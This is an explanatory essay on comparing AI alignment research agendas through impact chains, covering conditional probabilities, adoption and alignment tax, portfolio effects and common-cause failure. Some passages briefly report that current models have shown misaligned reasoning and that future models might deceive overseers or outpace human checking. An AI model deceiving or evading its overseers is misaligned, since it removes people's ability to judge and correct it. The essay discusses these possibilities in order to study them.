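# Shared and agenda-specific steps when comparing the impact of alignment research agendas

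## What an impact chain is and why comparisons of agendas go wrong

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, including future systems more capable than the people who build them. Researchers disagree about how to do this and pursue many agendas, each a research programme with its own central idea about how to make AI systems safe. Arb Research, a group that reviews the field every year, described dozens of them in December 2025. Anyone who funds this work or plans a career in it ends up comparing agendas, as Daniel Dewey did in a review of foundational work for the funder Open Philanthropy.

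One such comparison, between foundational theory and applied work, has gone on for years. Researchers in agent foundations, the best-known branch of foundational theory, try to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically, in the hope that the results will help to align very powerful systems. Applied researchers train and test current language models and measure whether their behaviour improves. Applied work has become far larger. Arb Research estimates, very roughly, that the staff who refine current models by training on their outputs fill more than 500 full-time posts. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), although shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable and the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

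Critics of theoretical alignment research usually complain that it is far removed from anything developers do. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* dismissed alignment researcher Paul Christiano's theoretical programme as an attempt to solve the problem with "galaxy-brained math proofs", arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning (the technique behind current AI) has come from experiment. In *Agent foundations*, the theorist Altair (2025) admitted finding it hard even to think how experiments would bear on the work. An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that for every mathematical model that predicts something about a complex system, a million similar-looking ones fail, and that only experiment shows which kind a researcher has. *How theory can help AI safety*, written by agent foundations researchers, concedes that it is very difficult to see how papers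 on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, will lead programmers at OpenAI to type anything different.

Defenders of theory reply that applied work is also far from its goal, and that applied researchers leave most of the remaining steps unstated. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, likens much of the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is there. Some applied researchers do explain why an easier problem is worth solving, for instance because near-term AI might then help with the harder ones. But Wentworth claims that researchers most often don't ask whether solving the easier problem brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues more mildly that making today's products friendly may help, but that any full plan has to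 solve a different problem at some stage. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay disagreed with him, and thought that much so-called streetlighting was sound prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on. A reader of the other essay asked for evidence that present methods would fail on more capable models, and a second reader responded by asking for evidence that they would succeed.

Both complaints can be true at once. Comparing the lengths of two agendas' impact chains is misleading if one chain is traced to the end and the other stops at its first publishable result. It is just as misleading to count an obstacle that every agenda faces, such as persuading an AI company to use the method, against only one of them.

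An impact chain is the sequence of events that must all happen for an agenda's research to make deployed AI safer. Each event is a link, or step. A link is shared if every agenda under comparison needs it, and agenda-specific if only one does. Which links are shared therefore depends on what is being compared. For example, if two agendas both rely on reading a model's internal workings correctly, that link is shared when they are compared with each other but agenda-specific when either is compared with a project in pure mathematics.

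### Theory of change

People who evaluate social programmes use chains like this, which they call "theories of change". *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* (Williams, 2018) describes a theory of change as a set of logical steps from inputs through activities, outputs and intermediate outcomes to final outcomes. Every step depends on assumptions about the setting, and the programme works only where those assumptions hold.

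Williams describes a 1990s nutrition programme in rural Tamil Nadu, India, that gave extra food to pregnant and nursing mothers and their children, and advised the mothers to eat more during pregnancy rather than less. Malnutrition and stunting fell significantly. Bangladesh then copied the programme, and mothers there learned the same lessons about nutrition, but malnutrition did not change. In rural Tamil Nadu mothers usually did the shopping and decided who ate what, whereas in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law divided the food. The programme had assumed that mothers controlled the household's food, so that teaching them would lead them and their children to eat more. Nobody needed to state this assumption in Tamil Nadu, but it was false in Bangladesh, so the programme failed there even though its earlier steps had succeeded.

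A chain can also break at a step its designers thought trivial. A small randomised trial in New Jersey found strong benefits from Tools of the Mind, a curriculum meant to train self-control and working memory in young children. When other states adopted it, evaluators found negative effects relative to a control group. Teachers had carried out most of the formal activities, but an ordinary school day left little time for free play, which the children turned out to need in order to absorb what the activities taught.

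Williams proposes writing out the chain from the place where the programme worked, listing the assumptions each step needs, and setting the facts of the new place beside them. The result depends on the judgement of whoever does it, and it indicates only whether the programme would do better or worse than before, not by how much. It still makes the assumptions explicit. Williams uses "context" to include time, scale and the organisation in charge as well as geography, so the method applies fairly easily to alignment. For a training method, a more capable model is a new context, and so is a move from a research team to a company with a release date.

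### Two chains written out

Arb Research gives a theory of change for almost every agenda in its review. The one for agent foundations has three stages: understand agents and what it means for them to be aligned, identify the conditions that an aligned system must meet, and use that knowledge to design safe systems. The one for training current models is an unordered list of about a dozen assumptions, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model, that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that tuning for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. The website version of the review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), repeats this list for one method, inoculation prompting, in which trainers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour does not lead to worse misbehaviour. Arb Research spent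 about two hours on each entry and says it lacks specialist knowledge, so the entries are better evidence of how people describe these agendas than of what the agendas need.

Written as an impact chain, foundational theory needs something like the following:

1. Researchers arrive at a correct mathematical account of agents and of what it means for one to be aligned.
2. They derive from it the conditions that an aligned system must meet.
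3. The systems that developers build resemble the mathematical agents closely enough for those conditions to apply.
4. Someone turns the conditions into a design or training procedure that engineers can carry out.
5. Developers of the most capable systems adopt it (shared).
6. They keep using it under competitive pressure (shared).

A training method tested on current models needs these:

1. The method improves the behaviour of current models in tests.
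2. The tests measure the property that matters and not just its appearance.
3. The improvement carries over to more capable models, including in situations that people cannot check.
4. Developers of the most capable systems adopt the method (shared).
5. They keep using it under competitive pressure (shared).

Critics of theory mostly attack its third and fourth links. The anonymous commenter on Altair's post cited a prediction that the first very capable AI systems will be a tangle of makeshift parts with no clearly separate goal. If so, a theory of tidy agents might not describe them. Another commenter replied that Turing machines, information theory and much of Galileo's physics began with reasoning from first principles. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested them by experiment. That repeats the demand for link 3 but does not show that agent foundations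 cannot meet it. For link 4, a theorist quoted in *Why theorems?* hopes to use mathematical results to design training setups that select for safe properties.

Theory may also have an effect without supplying a procedure. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of chaos theory, which gave forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. A similar theorem might lead engineers to avoid a whole class of AI designs. That would replace link 4 with an easier one, though developers would still have to act on the theorem.

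In applied agendas, link 2 is easy to overlook because a published experiment seems to include it. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter suspects that some empirical alignment papers do not measure what their authors think they do, since the assumption behind a measurement is often "implicit and unstated". *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work. It puts the design of tests and metrics closer to the conceptual side, and observes that this design is often the hardest part of empirical research. An applied agenda therefore includes the theoretical problem of designing its tests and metrics.

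When defenders of theory speak of missing steps, they mean link 3. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers current models fairly well aligned, but argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 that researchers had not yet encountered the hard version of the problem. People could still read a record of what a model had done and judge it, which they may be unable to do with a system smarter than they are. The misaligned behaviour seen so far was also easy to catch, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning. Hubinger was most worried about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Two years earlier, Hubinger had put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in 2025 still saw little evidence either way. Hubinger favours a proposal to have current models research the hard cases, but those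 models must themselves be trustworthy, which adds another link to the chain.

The third link of each chain is agenda-specific, even though both links seem to cross the same gap. In the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether the field goes back and forth too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Theorists have to get from the abstract agent to the real machine, while applied researchers have to get from the present machine to a stronger one, and either step could happen without the other.

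Neither of the two entries in Arb Research's review mentions adoption or survival under competition, yet a method protects nobody if no developer uses it, and a developer that has adopted one may drop it when a rival pulls ahead without it. The alignment tax is the extra resources a developer spends, or the performance it loses, by using a safety method. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides money, LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, computing power and weaker performance. The tax could be zero, or so large that alignment destroys all performance and the developer must either deploy an unaligned system or go without. Contributors to LessWrong expect the real case to lie in between. Christiano said that companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or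 researchers can lower it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Arb Research also lists an agenda for finding methods with a negative alignment tax, which improve both safety and capability.

The size of the tax can differ between agendas. According to *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, progress on aligning products is profitable because it immediately makes AI more useful. If that is right, developers should be more willing to adopt a training method for current models than a theory-derived design that restricts what a system may do. Adoption would then be an unequal shared link, meaning that every agenda needs it but some are more likely to get it than others.

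### Combining the links

Comparing whole chains takes a rule for putting the links together. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step with a third event, C, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

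The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another. When A, B and C are all the steps an outcome requires, the product is a conjunctive estimate.

Suppose someone orders a book on Monday as a present for Friday. The shop has it in stock with probability 0.8. If the book is in stock, the shop posts it the same day with probability 0.9. A book posted on Monday arrives by Friday with probability 0.75, and one posted later always arrives too late. The present therefore arrives on time with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54.

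It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this calculation. Over all such orders, the shop posts the book on Monday 72% of the time, and the book arrives by Friday 54% of the time. Multiplying these overall rates gives 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.54, or about 0.31, which is too low because it counts the risk of an empty shelf three times and the risk of late posting twice. But dividing the events into different steps does no harm. "The shop posts the book on Monday" can be a single step with probability 0.72, and 0.72 × 0.75 is again 0.54.

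In both alignment chains, the final factor is described as the probability that a method survives competition, given everything before it. But the preceding events differ. In one chain, developers have adopted a design that came out of a theorem, and in the other, they have adopted a training method that had already worked on their earlier products.

A fair comparison therefore depends on which steps can be left out. A shared step cancels out of the ratio between two agendas' chances of success if, and only if, its conditional probability is the same in both chains. The comparison must also account for correlation, since several steps can have a common cause. For example, an industry unwilling to accept any alignment tax would make both adoption and survival less likely for every agenda. The question that started the dispute also remains, which is whether the number of steps is informative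 about an agenda's chance of success, given that the book is equally likely to arrive whether we count two steps or three.

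## When a shared step cancels out and when it does not

Both of the chains above end with the same two links: developers adopt the method, and they keep using it under competition. A comparison can treat the pair as one link, lasting adoption. Let aᵢ be the product of agenda i's specific links, each conditional on the ones before it. This is the chance that the agenda's research succeeds. Let sᵢ be the chance of lasting adoption, given that the research has succeeded. By the chain rule, the agenda's chance of success is aᵢ × sᵢ, and the ratio between two agendas is

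(a₁ × s₁) / (a₂ × s₂) = (a₁ / a₂) × (s₁ / s₂)

Adoption drops out only if s₁ / s₂ equals 1, which means that s₁ = s₂.

Adoption is a different event in each chain because the methods differ, but some shared links are the same event in both. For example, new research can help only if dangerous AI systems arrive late enough for developers to use it. If both chains start with that event, its probability is not conditional on anything specific to either agenda, so it is the same in both and cancels exactly. The probabilities of the later links must then be conditional on that event.

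Take two invented agendas, Light and Heavy, named after what their methods would cost a developer:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds (a) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of adoption, given success (s) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of both (a × s) | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Someone who leaves out adoption because both agendas need it compares 0.2 for Light with 0.3 for Heavy and picks Heavy. With adoption included, the probabilities of success are 0.16 for Light and 0.12 for Heavy, so Light is a third more likely to succeed.

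An analyst can leave adoption out and still pick the right agenda even if the two adoption chances are not exactly equal. Heavy's research is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as Light's, so Light comes out ahead only if its adoption chance is more than 1.5 times Heavy's. An analyst who cannot estimate the adoption chances may still be able to judge whether the gap is that wide. If Light's research had only a 0.02 chance of success, its adoption chance would have to be more than 15 times Heavy's for Light to come out ahead. An analyst who left adoption out would then almost certainly pick the right agenda, but could still misstate the size of its lead.

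Companies that choose between industrial research projects face the same problem. *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield 1996), written for the US Department of Commerce, gives a project's chance of economic success as the product of three probabilities: technical success, commercialisation given technical success, and economic success given commercialisation. Every project needs to be commercialised, but the probability of commercialisation seemed to be higher in firms whose research and marketing staff worked closely together. Executives at 18 firms estimated that about 50% more projects would have succeeded economically if marketing and production staff had made proper use of the results. These data are from the 1970s and compare firms, so they show that take-up can vary but not how much it varies between alignment methods. General Electric allowed for differences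 between projects in one of its scoring formulas, which multiplied a project's score for how easily it could move into operations by its scores for technical difficulty, the laboratory's competitive position and the fit with the laboratory's resources.

### Separating willingness from cost

Adoption often has one part that is common to all methods and another that is not. Let w be the chance that developers are willing to take up any outside safety method at all, and let cᵢ be the chance that willing developers take up method i and keep it. Then sᵢ = w × cᵢ, and the ratio between two agendas becomes

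(a₁ / a₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

The common factor w cancels, but the factor that depends on each method's cost remains. The cancellation is valid only if success in either agenda would have the same effect on the industry's willingness.

In the example, w could be 0.8, with a cost factor of 1 for Light and 0.5 for Heavy. Multiplying each research chance by its cost factor gives 0.2 for Light and 0.15 for Heavy, a ratio of four to three. Multiplying both by w gives 0.16 and 0.12, which is the same ratio.

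The split also helps when nobody knows w. If w could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, Light's chance of success lies between 0.02 and 0.18 and Heavy's between 0.015 and 0.135. The ranges overlap almost completely, but Light is a third more likely to succeed at every value of w. *Factoring cost-effectiveness*, an essay on choosing between charitable projects, makes the same point about whole causes. Someone may be very unsure how much good comes from cutting carbon emissions, and equally unsure about helping communities adapt to climate change. Both benefits depend on how bad climate change will be, so their ratio may be easier to estimate than either one alone. The essay recommends splitting a comparison into parts that each compare similar things.

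The remaining factor is cost, which needs an estimate for each method. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts delay before release as one of the costs, and proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power a model needs, when in use, to make up for it. By this measure, a model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. According to the post, even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily move to a cheaper supplier. A safety standard that bound every developer would weaken this effect and probably bring the cost factors closer together, so adoption would come closer to cancelling out.

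A method's cost factor can differ between uses. AI systems that do alignment research inside a company do not compete for customers, so lost performance should matter less there, according to the post. If such research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the new model, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. A method too expensive for a commercial chatbot might still be affordable for internal alignment research.

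A method's alignment tax may also change as models improve. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) divides the tax into a part that vanishes as models grow and a part that remains at any size. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) also lets the tax vary with the technology's capability. Two methods with the same tax on current models could therefore have different chances of adoption on later models, where they are most needed.

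Which drawbacks matter most depends on the kind of competition developers face. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, meaning how soon a system is ready. In one scenario, a single AI system improves so fast that whoever builds it first controls the future, so date matters most. In another, AI systems take over the economy across several decades, and the cheapest and most capable designs win.

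Kokotajlo then rates some safety proposals. Value learning, which trains advanced AI to have human values, would cost little and barely reduce performance but would probably take a long time to get right, so it suits the gradual scenario. Iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to imitate humans and then scales them up, could be ready sooner but would be more expensive and perform less well, so it suits the race. Kokotajlo expects impact regularisation, which designs AI systems to avoid large effects on the world, to compete well in the gradual scenario's economy but badly in a long political conflict, since an adviser to a world leader has to have an effect. Kokotajlo calls these ratings "mere hot takes" and offers them only as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about the proposals, but they show how the ranking on adoption can reverse from one scenario to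 another.

A step can cancel out on average across scenarios even if it doesn't cancel within any one of them. Suppose the race and the gradual scenario are equally likely, and research success is equally likely in both. Value learning has an adoption chance of 0.2 in the race and 0.6 in the gradual scenario, and iterated distillation and amplification has 0.6 and 0.2. Both average 0.4, so adoption cancels out of the overall comparison. But an analyst who becomes confident about which scenario is coming has to include adoption in the comparison again, because the two agendas' chances differ within each scenario.

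### Deciding where an extra grant should go

A funder usually decides where to put the next grant, and seldom which agenda should exist at all. If a grant changes the research chance by Δa and the adoption chance by Δs, the agenda's chance of success rises from a × s to (a + Δa) × (s + Δs). The increase is

s × Δa + a × Δs + Δa × Δs

If the grant does not affect adoption, Δs is zero and only s × Δa is left. The shared step then cancels between two agendas when s₁ = s₂, as before. The current chance that the research succeeds, a, also drops out, so an agenda that will probably fail can be the better place for a grant if the grant raises its chance of success by more.

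Suppose Light and Heavy now both have an adoption chance of 0.5. A grant would raise Light's research chance from 0.2 to 0.22, or Heavy's from 0.3 to 0.31. Light gains 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and Heavy gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The money should therefore go to Light, although Heavy is more likely to succeed.

Now suppose Heavy's researchers would use part of the grant to reduce their method's alignment tax, which would raise its adoption chance to 0.55. Heavy's gain becomes 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0205, about twice Light's. Most of that gain comes from the higher chance of adoption, a step an analyst might have left out because both agendas need it. A shared step therefore cancels in a marginal comparison only if the research doesn't change its probability, and work to reduce the alignment tax is meant to change the probability of adoption.

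Because of the term a × Δs, the same improvement in adoption is worth more for a method whose research is likely to succeed, and nothing for a method that can't work.

All these changes have to be measured against what would happen without the grant. If another funder would have paid for the same work, Δa is close to zero however good the work is. Mansfield describes an oil company whose analysts began each study by identifying what the company would do without the innovation, and counted only the benefit beyond that. The company later gave up its forecasting model. One of the main problems was predicting how the results of successful research would be used, which is the adoption link again.

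### Payoffs, costs and the option of funding neither

The comparison also depends on how valuable each agenda's success would be. Heavy's method might work on systems that people can no longer supervise, while Light's might work only on systems that people can still supervise. If that makes Heavy's success twice as valuable, Heavy's original figure of 0.12 doubles to 0.24 while Light's stays at 0.16, so Heavy is ahead again. The full ratio therefore has a third fraction, v₁ / v₂, where v is the value of success, and it cancels only if the two successes are equally valuable.

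A common factor does not cancel when an analyst subtracts costs. In Mansfield's formula for a company maximizing expected profit, each project contributes its probability of success times its profit if it succeeds, minus its research cost. Suppose that success is worth 100 units for either agenda, and that Light costs 10 units and Heavy costs 7. With success chances of 0.16 and 0.12, Light yields a net 6 units and Heavy a net 5. If developers' general willingness, w, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, both chances halve, and the net yields become −2 for Light and −1 for Heavy. Light is still a third more likely to succeed, but it now has the lower net yield, and neither agenda is worth its cost.

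Whether to fund either agenda depends on the size of the product of all its factors, including the shared ones, so nothing cancels in that decision. A low value of w counts against funding alignment methods at all, even though it cannot count against Heavy in a comparison with Light.

General willingness, w, also affects the choice between research and governance, which here means work that makes developers readier to pay the alignment tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, lists persuading individual actors and helping them to coordinate as ways to do this. Suppose a grant could raise either Light's research chance or w by 0.02. Light's research chance is 0.2 and its cost factor is 1, as before. If w is 0.8, the research grant raises Light's chance of success by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and the governance grant raises it by 0.2 × 0.02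 = 0.004. If w is 0.1, the research grant adds only 0.002, while the governance grant still adds 0.004. These figures understate the value of governance, because it would help Heavy too. An analyst therefore needs an estimate of w to compare either agenda with governance, but not to compare Light with Heavy.

### Why counting steps misleads

The number of links in an agenda's chain depends partly on who writes the chain. As with the book order, splitting a link of 0.6 into links of 0.75 and 0.8 lengthens the chain without changing the product. This weakens the objection, which critics sometimes raise, that an agenda needs many things to go right.

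Even when two analysts divide their chains equally finely, the longer chain can have the higher overall probability. Nine links at 0.97 each multiply to 0.76, while three at 0.6 each multiply to 0.22. The nine-link chain remains more probable than the three-link chain as long as its links average more than about 0.84.

Drug development is a chain whose links have been measured. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each testing one drug for one condition. The success rates were 47.3% in Phase I trials, 28.0% in Phase II, 55.0% in Phase III and 91.8% at regulatory approval, which multiply to 6.7%. A drug that has passed Phase II has about a 50% chance of passing both remaining links, compared with a 28% chance of passing Phase II alone. If approval were certain, the overall rate would rise only from 6.7%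 to 7.3%, but if Phase II were certain, it would rise to 23.9%. When comparing alignment agendas, it is therefore more useful to look for each chain's hardest link than to count the links. An agenda's overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance of passing its hardest link, so one link at 5% limits the agenda to 5% even if the chain has only two links.

A fictional dialogue about AI risk applies the arithmetic to a much longer list. One character, Doomimir, argues that two dozen things might change as AI systems go from being weaker than humans, who can still correct them, to being stronger. Doomimir says that even if people anticipated three-quarters of those changes, not all of their solutions would work on the first critical try.

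The other character, Simplicia, suspects that this argument could make anything look unlikely. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 0.9, and a sceptic breaks that outcome into 24 conditions. Giving each a probability of 0.95 sounds generous, but if the conditions are independent, the combined probability is only 0.29. To reach 0.9, each condition needs a probability of about 0.996, which few people would feel comfortable stating. The probabilities don't have to be equal, though. If success with the first condition is good evidence of success with the rest, the first could be 0.95 and each of the others about 0.998.

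Simplicia compares the argument with a case against AI image generators. A sceptic could once have argued that an image generator would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right, and that nobody could solve so many separate problems at the first attempt. Image generators exist anyway. One reader objected that developers did not succeed at the first attempt. Early generators produced bizarre pictures, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. This is a good objection to the comparison, since Doomimir is worried about a situation that allows no second attempt, but it does not affect the arithmetic.

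A list of 24 conditions is compatible with a 90% chance of success, but the arithmetic gives no reason to believe the chance is that high, so it doesn't settle the dispute in Simplicia's favour either. Simplicia would need to explain why dealing with some of the changes makes it likely that people can deal with the rest. Doomimir would need to explain why each change would still be dangerous after people had dealt with the earlier ones, but in the dialogue he only answers that the question is stupid.

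### What a count is worth

Adding a required condition to an outcome can never make it more likely, because P(A and B) is at most P(A) for any A and B. So if one chain has every step of another, with the same probabilities, plus one more step, the longer chain cannot be more likely to succeed.

One agenda's steps rarely include all of another's. The six links of the theory chain above do not include all five links of the training chain, so the rule does not rank them. An added step also usually has a purpose. Hubinger's extra link, that the models doing alignment research must be trustworthy, can on its own only lower the chance of success. Using models for this research is still worthwhile if their help raises the chance of aligning later systems by enough to outweigh that reduction.

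A step is required only if the agenda cannot have an impact without it. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that someone turns a theorem into a usable training procedure. If nobody does, there is still a 0.2 chance that the theorem protects people by leading engineers to avoid a dangerous class of designs. The combined chance that the theorem helps is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. An analyst who treats the procedure as required would use 0.3 and underrate the agenda.

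Engineers do use counts when they know little else. The US military handbook *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991) describes a "parts count" method for early design work and a more detailed method for when engineers know the actual circuits. The parts count method generally also requires information about the quality of the parts and the environment in which the equipment will operate. It usually predicts more failures than the detailed method.

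A simple model of complete ignorance shows roughly how informative the number of links is on its own. Suppose each link's probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A chain of five links then succeeds with an average probability of 0.031 and a chain of six with 0.016, but the six-link chain still has the higher probability in 38% of cases. (This equals the chance of at least six heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Minus the logarithm of each link's probability is distributed like the waiting time between random arrivals, so the six-link chain is more likely to succeed when six arrivals in one stream come before five in another.) With nine links against three, the longer chain has the higher probability only about 3% of the time. Someone who knows only the lengths of two chains can therefore learn a lot from a large difference but not very much from a difference of one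 link.

Any knowledge about the links should replace this estimate. The model also relies on the two chains being divided equally finely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. The theory chain has six links and the training chain has five, so someone who knew nothing about the links would slightly favour training. Dividing any one link of the training chain in two would remove that advantage.

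## Correlated steps within a chain and between agendas

The model of complete ignorance above drew each link's probability independently, so passing one link didn't change the chance of passing the next. In a real chain, several links often depend on the same cause. For example, a government that takes AI risk seriously might give researchers more time to finish a method and also make developers more willing to adopt and keep it. Such links are correlated, meaning that learning about one changes the probability of another. A common cause usually makes success within one chain more likely than the separate links suggest, but when several agendas share that cause, it makes it less likely that at least one of them will succeed.

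### Correlation within one chain

Suppose an agenda needs four links, and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to it. Each link passes with probability 0.9 in the favourable world and 0.1 in the unfavourable one, and within either world the links are independent. An analyst who doesn't know which world this is will give each link a probability of 0.5, and multiplying four of those gives 0.06. But the chain's true chance is the average of its chances in the two worlds:

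0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.33

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The first link passes with probability 0.5. If it does, the chance that the world is favourable rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second link has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two successes the world is almost certainly favourable, and the third and fourth links have probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.90. The product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90, which is again 0.33. Correct conditional probabilities already account for the correlation, so raising the result further would count it twice.

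It can be hard to estimate how likely a fourth step is to succeed given three earlier successes that haven't happened yet. It may be easier to identify the steps' common cause, estimate the probability of the whole chain in each scenario for that cause, and average the results. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios that could be used this way, which differ in the political will to address the risk. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work, and US government action would allow one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead over rivals, of two to nine months. An agenda that needs five years of research could finish only in the first scenario, where developers would probably also be more willing to adopt its results.

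Correlation also changes how much an extra link matters. With ten links instead of four, the chain in the example still succeeds with probability 0.17, whereas ten independent links at 0.5 would all pass with probability of about 0.001. Success depends mostly on whether the world is favourable, and each link after the first few lowers the remaining chance by only about a tenth. A rival agenda with four independent links at 0.6 each has a higher probability at every step, but its chance of success is only 0.13, compared with 0.33 for the first agenda's four-link chain.

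The effect can also go the other way. Suppose half of all possible methods are strict and half are lenient. Strict methods work with probability 0.8 and are adopted with probability 0.2, and lenient methods have the reverse. Both probabilities average 0.5 over all methods, and multiplying these averages gives a 0.25 chance that a method works and is adopted. The true chance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for either kind. If the methods that would work on dangerous systems tend to be expensive, and so are adopted less often, an analyst who uses the overall adoption rate will be too optimistic.

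### The ceiling on a portfolio

A funder who backs several agendas at once has a portfolio, and wants at least one of them to succeed. Suppose there are ten, and all of them need developers to be willing to use outside safety methods at all, which has a probability of 0.5. Given that, each agenda has a 0.4 chance of passing its remaining links, independently of the others. Each agenda then has an overall chance of 0.2. Treating the ten as independent gives a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is

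0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 0.50

If developers are unwilling, all ten agendas fail. Their willingness therefore doesn't affect how the ten rank, but it limits the portfolio's chance of success to 0.5. Five agendas already reach 0.46, so adding more can raise that chance by at most 0.04.

The ceiling changes where funding does the most good. An eleventh agenda of the same kind would add 0.0012 to the portfolio's chance of success, about an eighteenth of the gain calculated by treating the agendas as independent. Raising developers' willingness from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.10, compared with 0.04 for a funder with a single agenda, so work on the shared step becomes more valuable as the portfolio grows.

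A shared link can have the same probability for every agenda without being the same event. If developers made a separate decision about each agenda, each with a 0.5 chance of going well, the link would still not affect the ranking, but the portfolio's chance of success would indeed be 0.89. Adoption probably lies between a single shared event and fully separate ones, because willingness is common to all the agendas while each method has its own cost factor. If the 0.5 consists of a willingness of 0.8 and a cost factor of 0.625 for each method, the portfolio succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) = 0.75. To estimate what the agendas achieve together, an analyst therefore needs to know how much of adoption is common to all of them.

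The best addition to a portfolio may be an agenda that is unlikely to succeed. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) recommended covering as many reasonable assumptions as possible, so that at least some researchers would turn out to be right. One such assumption is that future AI systems will resemble present ones, which favours experiments on current systems. Krakovna considered the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations, somewhat controversial but useful, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

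Suppose, using invented numbers, that five experimental agendas each have an independent 0.4 chance of succeeding if future systems resemble present ones, and always fail otherwise. If the probability of resemblance is 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.46. A sixth such agenda would have a 0.2 chance of succeeding but would add only 0.016 to that chance. A theoretical agenda with a 0.1 chance, whether or not future systems resemble present ones, would add 0.1 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.054, more than three times as much. This added chance is a better defence of theory than the claim that its chain is likely to hold, though the defence still requires theory to have a chance well above zero. If the theoretical agenda's chance were 0.02, it would add less than the sixth experimental one.

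### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because they often install duplicate safety equipment and need to know how much the duplicates help. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components at about the same time. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives a teaching example in which two pressure sensors guard the same equipment. Each can fail on its own, but both can fail together if solids block their shared pipe connection or someone calibrates both wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause, such as the blockage, from the coupling factor, the property that exposes both sensors to it. Typical coupling factors are the same design, software, staff or location.

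A simple formula covers two safety barriers. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each barrier fails independently when no common cause has struck. The chance that both fail is then

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that a comparatively small common-cause probability, q_cc, can account for most of the chance of joint failure when the barriers are otherwise reliable. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.01, a common cause with a probability of only 0.001 makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. The same formula applies to the portfolio of ten agendas, with each agenda as a barrier, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

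Engineers often lack the data to model each common cause separately. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, replaces them all with one number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose a safety system has two identical channels and works if either does. Each channel fails undetected at a rate λ, and engineers test and repair them at intervals of τ. The average probability that the system doesn't work when someone needs it is approximately

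[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers the two channels failing separately, and the second covers both failing from a common cause. If λτ is 0.02, a single channel would be out of action 1% of the time. Two fully independent channels would both be out of action only 0.013% of the time. With β at 5%, that figure rises to 0.062%, and common causes account for four-fifths of it. Duplication still helps a great deal, but far less than it would if the channels were independent.

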